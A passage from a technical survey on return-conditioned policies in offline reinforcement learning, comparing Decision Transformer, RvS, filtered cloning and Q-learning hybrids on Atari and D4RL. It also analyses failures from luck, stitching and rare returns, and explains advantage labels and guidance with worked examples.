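### Scores, and a comparison with filtering

Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on 500,000 recorded steps from Atari games, 1% of the experience that a Q-learning system had gathered while learning to play. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer.

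| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Cloning all data | Cloning the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

These are averages of three training runs, and the Breakout score varied by almost 100 points between them.

The D4RL experiments used three simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. Each robot has three datasets. "Medium" comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training such a policy, and "medium-expert" is half medium and half expert data. Across the nine datasets, Decision Transformer scored an average of 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for plain cloning.

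Decision Transformer's lead over conservative Q-learning did not last. Chen and colleagues had copied the scores for conservative Q-learning from its original paper, which used an earlier release of the datasets. When Emmons and colleagues ran conservative Q-learning on the corrected release, it averaged 80.6.

Comparing Decision Transformer with filtered cloning tests whether a shared network gains anything from the poor runs, which the reweighting formula does not settle. On eight medium and medium-replay datasets, including a reaching task, Decision Transformer scored 56.1 on average and cloning the top tenth of runs scored 56.7. The two also performed similarly in a grid world where the system had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 10,000 random walks labelled by success, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, filtered cloning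 95.1%, and conservative Q-learning 13.3%.

The results were different on Atari, where filtered cloning did badly at every cut-off that Chen and colleagues tried. The top tenth of 500,000 steps is too little to learn from, so poor runs evidently help when data are scarce. However, cloning everything without return labels also beat every filtered version in all four games, so much of the benefit comes from the extra data. Adding the labels helps further in Breakout and Pong, a little in Seaquest, and not at all in Qbert.

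### A simpler network

Emmons and colleagues tested whether the transformer was necessary. Their method, RvS (for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The label is either a state that the run reached later or the average reward over the rest of the run, and they simply joined it to the state. They compared eight algorithms in 26 environments, although not every algorithm appears in every environment. The averages for the three D4RL groups were:

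| Tasks | RvS, goal label | RvS, return label | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 53.5 | 25.6 | 19.8 | 41.4 | 16.7 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 54.0 | 1.0 | not tested | 36.7 | 51.5 |
| Locomotion | not tested | 54.7 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 39.6 |

The small network came within about two points of the transformer on locomotion, so most of Decision Transformer's performance there does not depend on its architecture. The kind of label made a much bigger difference. In the mazes, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so all failures get the same return label. A goal label also records where each failed run went. Emmons and colleagues speculate that this spatial information helps the network to generalise.

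The comparison is not quite even, because using goal labels requires somebody to tell the policy where the reward is, while the other methods receive only the rewards. Goal labels also have no obvious meaning for a task such as running fast.

Joining the label to the state had worked poorly in 2019, and Emmons and colleagues think the earlier networks may have lacked the right mix of capacity and regularisation. One network has to represent a different policy for every label, so it needs to be larger than is usual in reinforcement learning and may also need protection against overfitting. Dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each training step, helped on a small set of human kitchen demonstrations. It worsened results on the hopper's medium-expert data and in one maze, and had no effect on a pushing task. In the five goal-reaching tasks, a network that chose among discrete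 actions did at least as well as one with a single-peaked output, which is consistent with the averaging problem.

They advise widening the network until performance stops improving and then trying a little dropout. But measuring performance here means running the policy to see what return it gets, and offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid running the policy. The loss on held-out data is a poor substitute. In the kitchen tasks, settings with almost the same held-out loss differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

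Return-conditioned policies did worst on data from random behaviour, where RvS averaged 3.8, Decision Transformer 3.9 and conservative Q-learning 10.1.

### Choosing the target

The user also has to choose a target return, and the policy can respond to it erratically. On the walker's medium-expert data, Emmons and colleagues found that the policy scored about 70 with a target of 100 and about 105 with a target of 110. It reproduced one or the other of the two skill levels in the data and could not perform at a level between them. The researchers tuned the target for each group of tasks, choosing values from 40 to 110.

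Without tuning, the obvious target return is an expert's, even if nothing in the data comes close to it. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) found that RvS with this target scored 16.2 on the half-cheetah's medium data and −0.4, slightly worse than random, on its medium-replay data. Emmons and colleagues had reported 41.6 and 38.0 with tuned targets.

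Decision Transformer deteriorated much less under high targets because its attention layers can give the return tokens almost no influence on the output. Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by merging each state and return into one token, so that the model could not ignore the return without also ignoring the state. The altered model followed its target closely within the range of the data but deteriorated quickly when the target was above that range.

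Their repair has two parts. The first, trajectory weighting, makes training use high-return runs more often. They sort the runs into 20 bins by return and draw from each bin with a probability proportional to

f / (f + 0.01) · exp(−(R_max − R) / w)

where f is the bin's share of the runs, R is its average return, R_max is the highest return in the data and w is the gap between R_max and the 90th percentile. The exponential favours good runs. The fraction stops training from repeating a handful of runs too often: it is about 0.09 for a bin with 0.1% of the runs and 0.91 for a bin with 10%.

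The second part, conservative regularisation, deals with target returns above those in the data. It takes runs in the top 5% by return, raises their return labels by a random amount to at least R_max, and still trains the network to output the recorded actions. A target that is too high then produces the behaviour of the best recorded runs. With the expert's return as the target throughout, the full repair raised RvS's score on the nine locomotion datasets from 64.6 to 76.5 and Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9. Capping the target at the best return in the data is simpler, but it was not always the best choice for RvS without the repair. On one of the three walker datasets, 80% of that return worked better.

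*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) takes the choice away from the user. One model plays many Atari games, whose scores have very different ranges. As *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) describes, the model also learns to predict the return, and the prediction helps to set the target. At every step, the program samples a target R with probability proportional to

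P(R | history) · exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R_low and R_high are the bounds on the return and κ sets the degree of optimism. It then samples an action for that target. The first factor keeps the target plausible, and the second tilts it upwards.

At the warehouse fork, a return of 8 has probability 0.25 and a return of 4 has probability 0.75. With κ = 2 and bounds of 4 and 8, the program asks for 8 with probability 0.25 · e² / (0.25 · e² + 0.75) = 0.71, and the robot goes left 71% of the time. Weighted regression gave the same 71% at a temperature of 2, and the match is exact in general. Averaged over the sampled targets, the probability of an action is proportional to

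Σ P(a | s, R) · P(R | s) · exp(cR) = P(a | s) · E[exp(cR) | s, a]

with the sum over returns and c = κ / (R_high − R_low). The right-hand side is what regression with weights exp(cR) learns. The sampling procedure is thus the second half of the solution that Kumar and colleagues derived, carried out at run time, and it lets the user change the degree of optimism without retraining. It shares a weakness with other return labels in that some high returns are due to luck, which the next section takes up.

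### Whether the policy follows its target

Chen and colleagues reported that the returns Decision Transformer achieved were highly correlated with the targets it was given, and matched them almost perfectly on Walker, HalfCheetah and Pong. In Seaquest, setting a target above the highest return in the dataset produced returns that also exceeded that maximum.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tried targets across the whole D4RL range, ran the policy 30 times for each, and calculated the root-mean-square gap between target and score. For Decision Transformer on the half-cheetah medium-replay data, the gap was 30.9 points. A policy that ignored its target and always scored 37, Decision Transformer's usual score on these data, would have a gap of about 32 if the targets were evenly spread from 0 to 100, so the target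 had almost no effect. A narrower range of targets in the earlier plots might explain part of the disagreement, but the new result agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding about the return tokens.

Their own system, Q-ALIGN DT, trains a Q-function alongside the transformer. During training, it shifts the target by a random amount δ and compares the Q-values of the two resulting actions. If a higher target leads to an action with a lower Q-value, or a lower target to a higher one, it adds the difference to the loss:

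|Q(s, a for target R + δ) − Q(s, a for target R)|

Pairs in the right order add nothing. The Q-function trains on the actions that the policy produces for raised targets, so it can learn the value of behaviour that is better than the average in the log. A small convolutional layer also helps the return tokens influence the output.

Across the nine locomotion datasets, the average gap was 9.0, compared with 21.4 for Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang also tested the half-cheetah policy on running at a requested speed, a task it had not been trained for, by converting each speed into a target return. It scored −142, compared with −765 for Decision Transformer. The best method trained on the speed task, with expert examples as prompts, scored −39.

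A policy can score well without following its target return. Two earlier hybrids, QT and QCS, push a transformer's actions directly towards high Q-values. They score well but miss their targets by more than Decision Transformer does, with gaps of 34.2 and 32.8, because they tend to perform well whatever the target. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants the highest return.

### Where these policies stand now

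The nine locomotion datasets are the most common basis for comparison. The averages below come from several papers with different ways of choosing targets and settings, so gaps of a few points mean little.

| Method | Average score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 51.9 | Emmons and colleagues |
| RvS, tuned targets | 71.7 | Emmons and colleagues |
| Filtered cloning, top 10% | 74.0 | Emmons and colleagues |
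| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| RvS with both repairs | 76.5 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77.0 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Conservative Q-learning | 80.6 | Emmons and colleagues |
| QT | 89.8 | Yang and Zhang |
| QCS | 90.3 | Yang and Zhang |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | Yang and Zhang |

Pure return conditioning thus performs about as well as filtered cloning and a little worse than the better value-based methods. Hybrids that combine a conditioned transformer with a Q-function score highest. They lose some of the original simplicity because they again depend on value estimates for actions that may not be in the data. In mazes, where rewards are sparse, Q-ALIGN DT needs implicit Q-learning to prepare its Q-function.

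Early results suggested that Decision Transformer had its clearest advantage when rewards were sparse. When Chen and colleagues moved all of the hopper's reward to the end of each run, conservative Q-learning's scores fell to between 2 and 9, while Decision Transformer's hardly changed. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning and plain cloning on a wider set of tasks, and also found it preferable when rewards were sparse or data were poor.

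*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) added filtered cloning to the same set-up. With all reward moved to the end of each trajectory, filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, and won on seven of them. On two robot-arm tasks it succeeded 89% of the time, against 86% for Decision Transformer. These margins are within the variation between training runs, but filtered cloning used a network half the size and trained in about a third of the time. Conservative Q-learning averaged 40.8 on the locomotion datasets but scored between 42 and 83 on the three hopper datasets, so the earlier collapse was probably due partly to the implementation or the version of the data.

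Omori and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformer is not preferable when rewards are sparse. They suspect the same for frequent rewards, based on earlier papers rather than their own tests. Their experiments used the robot's joint positions and similar measurements as states, so they do not overturn the Atari result, where the input was images and the data were scarce. On Atari, Bhargava and colleagues found that five times as much data multiplied Decision Transformer's average score by 2.5.

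Omori and colleagues also trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data alone to see whether it had learned anything from the poor runs. Its locomotion average fell from 75.4 to 72.9, which suggests it had, but its success rate on the robot-arm tasks rose from 86% to 91%.

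## Where conditioning on returns fails

In most tasks in the previous section, the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result. Return conditioning can fail badly when results depend on chance. Even when they don't, it cannot combine the good parts of different runs, and it may need an enormous log to learn to achieve a high return.

### Lucky returns

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions. The safe action always returns 0.9, while the risky one returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. The log contains both equally often. If the user asks for a return of 1, the highest in the log, the policy always takes the risky action, because the safe action never returned 1. The policy then averages 0.1, while plain behaviour cloning would average 0.5.

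The runs labelled 1 include every winning gamble and no losing ones. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that no policy could produce such a set of runs in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat them as expert examples. In their example, the log contains three actions equally often. One always pays 1, another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays 1. Even with unlimited data, a policy asked for a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17.

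Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when return conditioning is safe. Their Theorem 1 covers runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Write f(s) for the target return in state s, s₁ for the starting state, and J for the average return of the resulting policy. The theorem has three assumptions:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded runs earn exactly the target return.
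- *Near-determinism*: every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
- *Consistency*: the target falls by each reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′), where s′ is the next state. Decision Transformer's subtraction loop does this.

The policy then falls short of its target by a limited amount:

average of f(s₁) − J ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

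The H² appears because a surprise can happen at any of H steps and can reduce the return by up to H. The 1/α appears because conditioning concentrates the surprises. If surprises happen in a fraction ε of cases and only a fraction α of runs reach the target, then up to ε/α of the runs that reach it may have done so because of a surprise. In a ten-step task with a maximum return of 10 and one surprise per thousand actions, the bound is 0.4 if half the runs reach the target. If only one run in a thousand reaches it, the bound is 100, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

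If ε is zero, the policy achieves exactly its target return. It is therefore optimal if the target is the best possible return and the log contains that return. Starting states may still vary at random, so this case includes many robotics problems.

In the example with the safe and risky actions, lowering the target to 0.9 solves the problem, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a case in which no target works. A good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, but it makes up only 10% of the logged attempts. The other 90% use a bad action that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. In 1,000 logged attempts, each action produces 90 returns of 1. Conditioning on a return of 1 therefore selects each action half the time and averages 0.5, while the good action alone would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the log, selects the bad action 99% of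 the time.

### Labels that leave out luck

Paster and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy reliably achieves a goal only if the label contains no information about the environment's randomness. Formally, given the history and the latest action, the label must not change the probability of the next state. A run's return usually violates this condition, but the average return of all runs with the same behaviour does not.

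Their method, ESPER, learns such averages in three phases:

1. A clustering network reads each run and assigns it to a group. An action predictor uses the group to predict the run's actions, and a dynamics model uses it to predict the next state. Training favours groups that help the action predictor and penalises groups that help the dynamics model.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
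3. An ordinary conditioned policy trains with these averages as labels in place of the returns.

The groups can separate safe runs from risky ones, but they should not separate risky runs that won from those that lost, since that would help the dynamics model. Every risky run then gets the label 0.1 and every safe run gets 0.9, so asking for 0.9 selects the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their gambling example, on Connect Four, and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The Connect Four opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time, and the data include a player that always plays there, presumably winning mostly when the opponent neglects it. The table gives each method's best average result, where 1 is the maximum:

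| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. ESPER improved with more data, but it needs a reasonably good dynamics model, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. The paper's text puts Decision Transformer's best Connect Four result at only 0.2, which doesn't match the paper's table.

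In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found further weaknesses in ESPER. Its dynamics model predicts states but not rewards, so ESPER can fail to remove the effect of luck in the rewards. Two groups with different behaviour can also have the same average return, and the policy then mixes their behaviours.

Yang and colleagues also disproved ESPER's theorem for policies that see only the current state. Suppose a run consists of two choices between 0 and 1, and one group contains the runs 00 and 11. Such a policy learns to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, so half of its runs are 01 or 10, which belong to another group. But if each reward depends only on the current state and action, the average return is still correct, because 0 and 1 are still equally common at each step. Yang and colleagues therefore require only that the average return match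 the prediction.

Their method replaces the return with a learned label z, a vector that summarises the next 20 steps. Limiting the total amount of information in z would be simpler, but a tight limit also removes information about the actions, while a loose one lets luck back in. Instead, they restrict only information about chance:

MI(r; z | history, s, a) = 0 and MI(s′; z | history, s, a) = 0

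MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another. The label can therefore contain information about future actions but not about how the environment will respond to them. A penalty in the training loss enforces the two conditions approximately.

The user cannot write such a label by hand, so another network learns V(z), the average return of runs with label z. At run time, the program samples many labels plausible for the starting state and uses the one with the highest V. If the two conditions hold exactly and the networks are perfect, the policy's true average return equals V(z).

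Yang and colleagues tested the bandit for which no target return works, using 1,000 samples. Return conditioning and filtered cloning both chose the two actions about equally often, while their own method came close to the best possible reward. In a second test, the system had to cross an icy grid where it sometimes slipped sideways. When 30% of the data-collecting policy's moves were random, Decision Transformer did about as well as their method. At 70%, Decision Transformer barely beat plain cloning, while their method still performed reasonably. Yang and colleagues note that their method does not solve the problem of joining runs together.

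### Joining parts of different runs

Many logs contain the pieces of a good run without containing the run itself. *Stitching* means putting such pieces together. A warehouse version of an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows why return labels get in the way. The log contains 200 runs of two moves each:

| Runs | Start | After one move | After two moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
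| 50 | Bay | Storeroom | Storeroom | 0 |
| 50 | Bay | Corridor | Empty room | 0 |
| 100 | Side door | Corridor | Shelf | 1 |

A new robot starts at the bay. It should go to the corridor and then to the shelf, but no recorded run did both.

Dynamic programming, the principle behind Q-learning, finds this route. It computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The corridor is worth 1, because one move from there leads to the shelf. Moving from the bay to the corridor is therefore worth 1, while moving to the storeroom is worth 0. The calculation uses individual moves, so it doesn't matter that they came from different runs.

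Return conditioning uses labels that describe whole runs. Every run from the bay has the label 0, so no data match a request for 1 there. A request for 0 sends the robot to the corridor half the time. The target is still 0 when the robot arrives, and every run that left the corridor with that label went to the empty room, so the conditioned robot never reaches the shelf.

The user could break the consistency rule and raise the target to 1 in the corridor. A policy that takes only the current state and the target as input would then go to the shelf, and half of all runs would succeed. This doesn't work for Decision Transformer, which also takes the earlier steps as input, because no robot in the data came from the bay and earned a return of 1.

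Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed the difference by steering a simulated point around a wall to a goal. In the easier dataset, some runs went from the start to a region from which other runs reached the goal. RvS, the small network that sees only the current state, did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The harder dataset added runs that led away from that region, and RvS failed too. It had succeeded on the easier dataset by defaulting to the most common behaviour, which happened to lead in the right direction.

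In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address the consistency rule's weakness by replacing the target at every step with the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state. In a deterministic task, this never does worse than a consistent target, because the chosen action leads to a state from which some recorded run earned the rest of the target return. The next target is therefore at least as high as the old target minus the reward, and it may be higher if a different run did better from that state.

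In the warehouse, the highest recorded return from the bay is 0 and the highest from the corridor is 1. The robot goes to the corridor only half the time, because its label at the first move is based only on complete recorded runs, but once there it always reaches the shelf. Liu and colleagues also define a multi-step version of the label and prove that, with enough steps, it leads to the best policy that the data support. Previously, only dynamic programming had that guarantee.

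The basic version needs about as much data as ordinary return conditioning, and it outperformed RvS and Decision Transformer on a simulated point mass and on D4RL. With dynamic programming added, it performed about as well as QT, one of the hybrids in the previous section. However, asking for the highest recorded return makes the method sensitive to luck again. In the example with the safe and risky actions, that return is 1, so the method would choose the risky action.

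Liu and colleagues also describe earlier fixes that lack this guarantee. The Elastic Decision Transformer shortens its history when the earlier steps are unhelpful, which addresses Decision Transformer's problem in the corridor. Another method, discussed in the next section, replaces the recorded returns with estimates from a value function.

### Returns that are too rare to learn from

Return conditioning can also need an impractical amount of data, even when nothing depends on chance and the log contains every useful move. In an example equivalent to one from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a robot chooses between two rooms. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the left room or 0.5 for each step it stays in the right, and nothing more once it leaves. The best plan is to enter the left room and stay. In the log, robots enter each room half the time, and at each step they stay with probability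 0.1 in the left room and 0.5 in the right.

A return of 5 takes five stays in the left room, which has a probability of about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the right room it takes ten stays, with a probability of about 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,000. A robot asked for a return of 5 will therefore choose the right room more than fifty times as often as the left. The same bias applies to every positive target that is possible in the right room.

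Only a target above H/2 selects the left room, because the right room can never yield that much. But such a return requires more than H/2 unlikely stays in a row. With 20 steps, fewer than one run in ten billion achieves it, and every two additional steps multiply the number of runs needed by ten. Dynamic programming needs only examples of what staying does in each room, and a hundred runs would provide enough, with about five stays on the left.

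The same dependence appears in the general bound for limited data. The gap between the trained policy and the ideal conditioned policy is at most

(C/α) · H² · √(2L)

where L is the excess training loss, C limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the log does, and α is again the share of runs that reach the target, now required in every state. If α shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, the bound becomes useless unless the loss is extremely small. Filtered cloning has the same problem in another form, because the filter may have to keep an exponentially small part of the log.

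Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this limit with 100 random walks of a simulated point, which tended to drift towards the top right. The goal was a region in the centre. In one version, each step in a "ring of fire" around the goal gave a reward of -1. Since the ring was larger than the goal, walks that reached the goal usually lost more reward than they gained, so few or none had a positive return. The return-conditioned policies never achieved one. They also struggled when the reward was 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, they performed well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

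On most of the D4RL datasets tested, the two dynamic programming methods beat both cloning and return conditioning. The gap was largest in the mazes with the four-legged robot. These tasks involve no chance, so luck cannot explain the gap, which leaves missing returns and stitching as possible causes. The kind of label may also play a part, as it did in the earlier maze results. On the 25 human demonstrations of pen twirling, Decision Transformer outperformed implicit Q-learning, and the other dynamic programming method was highly unstable. Dynamic programming recovered on a dataset of 5,000 expert runs. Return conditioning thus seems best suited to small datasets of good but imperfect behaviour.

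### How this fits with the guarantee of improvement

Russo's trust-region theorem implies that exact success conditioning cannot lower the chance of success from any state, where success is whatever the user defines it to be. In the example with the safe and risky actions, asking for a return of 1 raised the chance of earning exactly 1 from 5% to 10%, but lowered the average return from 0.5 to 0.1. A return of 1 is only a proxy for the true objective, which is a high average return.

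Russo's random success labels for graded returns, which he calls faithful, avoid this problem. Safe runs succeed 90% of the time and risky runs 10%, so conditioning on success gives the safe action a probability of 0.9 and raises the average return from 0.5 to 0.82.

His Proposition 7.1 compares the two kinds of label. The gain is the average advantage of the actions that the new policy chooses, measured on the true reward. Then

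gain with proxy / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ / I) · corr(A, Ã)

Here, I is the action-influence from the earlier section, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success, and A is the advantage. Tildes mark the same quantities for the proxy. The correlation is taken over the behaviour policy's actions, and Russo calls it alignment.

The proof uses the earlier formula for a success-conditioned policy. With the proxy, each action's probability changes by the fraction Ã/Ṽ, where Ṽ is the overall chance of success under the proxy. The average true advantage therefore becomes Cov(A, Ã)/Ṽ. With faithful labels, the same calculation gives Var(A)/V. Dividing the first expression by the second and rearranging gives the proposition.

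In the example, the proxy separates the actions more sharply than the faithful labels do. Its action-influence is 1 and theirs is 0.64, so the square root is 1.25. But the proxy ranks the actions in the wrong order, because the action that is better on average never earns 1, so the correlation is −1. The ratio is therefore −1.25, which matches a loss of 0.4 against a gain of 0.32.

A proxy can also help. Russo imagines 100 slot machines with payouts between 0 and 1. One pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chooses among all 100 at random. Russo varies the shape of the payout distribution slightly across the 99 machines, but the table uses one typical shape for all of them (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5) to simplify the arithmetic.

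| What counts as success | Probability of choosing the special machine | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.85 | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| Payout above 0.95 | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.85 more than doubles the gain from faithful labels, because the special machine usually passes it and the others usually don't. At 0.99, the special machine rarely passes, and the others benefit from their widely varying payouts. Keeping the top few per cent of runs carries the same risk, because it also sets a threshold on the return. The best threshold in this example is high but not extreme, and a user who doesn't know the payout distributions has no simple way to find it.

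Conditioning on returns can fail even when the return is the true objective rather than a poor proxy, as in the bandit for which no target works. Conditioning on a return of 1 there raises the average from 0.18 to 0.5, consistent with the guarantee. The average falls short of 0.9 only because the method limits how much it raises the probability of rare actions.

In the warehouse, the guarantee does not cover the bay, because no recorded run from there succeeded. New data from a memoryless clone of the log would change this. The clone would go from the bay to the corridor half the time and from there to the shelf two thirds of the time, so a third of its runs from the bay would succeed. Conditioning on those successes would produce the right route. With a clone like this as the first policy, Brun and Sun's convergence result applies to repeated rounds. Stitching is therefore a problem of learning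 from a fixed log with whole-run labels, and one more round of data can be enough to solve it here.

The two-room problem is harder because of the target return, not because of imitation itself. For graded rewards, Brun and Sun's version of the update weights each action by the average return that follows it. No return follows leaving a room, so that action gets zero weight and the new policy always stays. With 20 steps, a single update raises the average return from about 0.3 to about 11, and the log only has to include some stays in each room. However, the update lowers the probability of entering the left room from 50% to 18%, because the recorded robots seldom stayed there long enough to benefit. With new data, that probability rises in later rounds, passing 60% after three more.

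### Several goals at once

The guarantee also doesn't cover the harm that relabelling can do by pooling behaviour from many goals. In a one-step example from Eysenbach and colleagues with two equally common goals, the relabelled policies earned about 13% less than the originals. A larger network or more data wouldn't help, because the pooling itself causes the loss.

They also prove that repeating the process can lower performance in every round. One of their examples has three goals and three actions, but two of the goals are enough to show why. The first goal requires action 1. The second succeeds 30% of the time with action 1 and 40% of the time with action 3. Suppose the policy starts with the best action for each goal. The pool then contains equal amounts of both actions, and conditioning on the second goal gives action 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.43. The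 new policy adds more of action 1 to the next pool, which raises that probability again. The success rate for the second goal falls from 40% to 35.7%, then 33.5%, then 32.2%, and approaches 30%.

The same kind of failure occurred in a multi-step navigation task where the system received one of two goals nine times as often as the other. With ordinary relabelling, the system learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because the pooled behaviour mostly led to the common goal. Dividing out the pooled behaviour, the repair described earlier, produced nearly optimal routes to both goals.

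Eysenbach and colleagues also question whether every run should count as a success at something. Treating some outcomes as failures reduces the bias from relabelling but leaves fewer training examples. In their experiment, this approach hurt performance when data were scarce and improved it when data were plentiful.

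## Conditioning on advantage, and its use in robots

The return of a single run depends on luck and later mistakes as well as on the action it labels, which causes most of the failures in the previous section. A learned estimate of the average return that follows an action is a better label, but it requires a value function, which return conditioning does not need.

### Relabelling returns with learned values

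Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, keep Decision Transformer unchanged and correct its training labels. They first run conservative Q-learning on the log to estimate the value V(s) of each state. Then they go through each run from the end to the start and compute new returns-to-go:

Rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + max(Rₜ, V(sₜ))

If the learned value of a state is higher than the return the run earned from there, the value replaces that return, and the correction carries back to all earlier steps. In the warehouse log where no run went from the bay through the corridor to the shelf, Q-learning gives the corridor a value of 1. The runs that went from the bay to the corridor and ended in the empty room are now labelled 1 at the bay instead of 0. A request for 1 therefore sends the robot to the corridor, and a policy that sees only the current state then continues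 to the shelf.

The method improved Decision Transformer in simulated mazes with a reward only at the goal:

| Maze | Decision Transformer | With relabelling | With discounted relabelling | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 41.8 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 49.6 |

The plain version performed worse because conservative Q-learning discounts later rewards. Far from the goal, its values were often too low to replace the recorded returns. Also discounting the returns fixed this, although the large maze needed a different discount factor.

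Relabelling also carries the value function's errors into the new return labels. On one walker dataset with delayed rewards, conservative Q-learning overestimated the value of most states, and relabelling lowered Decision Transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6. Relabelling doesn't remove luck either, because it keeps any recorded return that is higher than the learned value.

Yamagata and colleagues observe that Q-learning algorithms tend to prioritise the differences in value between actions over the exact values. An advantage needs only these differences, not the exact value that a return label requires.

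### Labels for single actions

An advantage label describes one action instead of a whole run. In the bandit where no target return works, the average return is 0.18, so the good action has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.18 = +0.72 and the bad one has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. Every attempt with the good action gets a positive label and every attempt with the bad action gets a negative one, whatever return it happened to get. Asking for a positive label therefore selects the good action every time and averages 0.9, while asking for a return of 1 averaged 0.5.

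The luck disappears only because Q averages over many attempts. Subtracting V from the return of a single run would not be enough, since a lucky bad attempt would score 1 − 0.18 = +0.82. In longer tasks, a common compromise uses the recorded rewards for the next N steps and the learned value for everything after them:

A ≈ rₜ + … + rₜ₊N₋₁ + V(sₜ₊N) − V(sₜ)

This removes the effect of luck and mistakes after the N steps, but not within them. A smaller N assigns credit more precisely and relies more on the value function.

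Conditioning on one-step advantages can also combine parts of different runs. In the warehouse log, the average recorded return is 0 from the bay and 2/3 from the corridor. Moving from the bay to the corridor therefore has an estimated advantage of 2/3, while moving to the storeroom has an advantage of 0. A policy conditioned on the label for advantages above zero goes to the corridor and then to the shelf.

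These averages come from ordinary regression on the log, with no maximum over untried actions, so they avoid the main cause of overestimation in Q-learning. However, they estimate how well the old behaviour does, not how well the best policy could do. Errors in them can also produce wrong labels.

### Guidance

Guidance lets the user choose at run time how strongly the policy favours actions labelled as good, which the labels alone don't determine. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies guidance to policies in a method called CFGRL.

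With "good" as the label, dividing the reweighting formula by the behaviour policy β gives

β(a | s, good) / β(a | s) = P(good | s, a) / P(good | s)

The left-hand side compares what the model does with the label and without it. Guidance raises this ratio to a power w and multiplies it by the unconditioned policy:

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) · [β(a | s, good) / β(a | s)]ʷ ∝ β(a | s) · P(good | s, a)ʷ

The term P(good | s) drops out because it is the same for every action. A power of 0 gives plain cloning and a power of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Higher powers strengthen the label's effect.

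In the earlier three-action example, ordinary conditioning on success gave a success rate of 0.50. With a power of 2, the three products are 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024, 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. Dividing each by their sum gives action probabilities of 0.13, 0.42 and 0.45, and a success rate of 0.64.

In a one-step task, each round of success conditioning multiplies the policy by the same success rates. Guidance that raises those rates to the power w therefore gives the same result as w rounds, without new data. In longer tasks the results differ, because an action's success rate changes as later behaviour improves, while guidance still uses the original rates.

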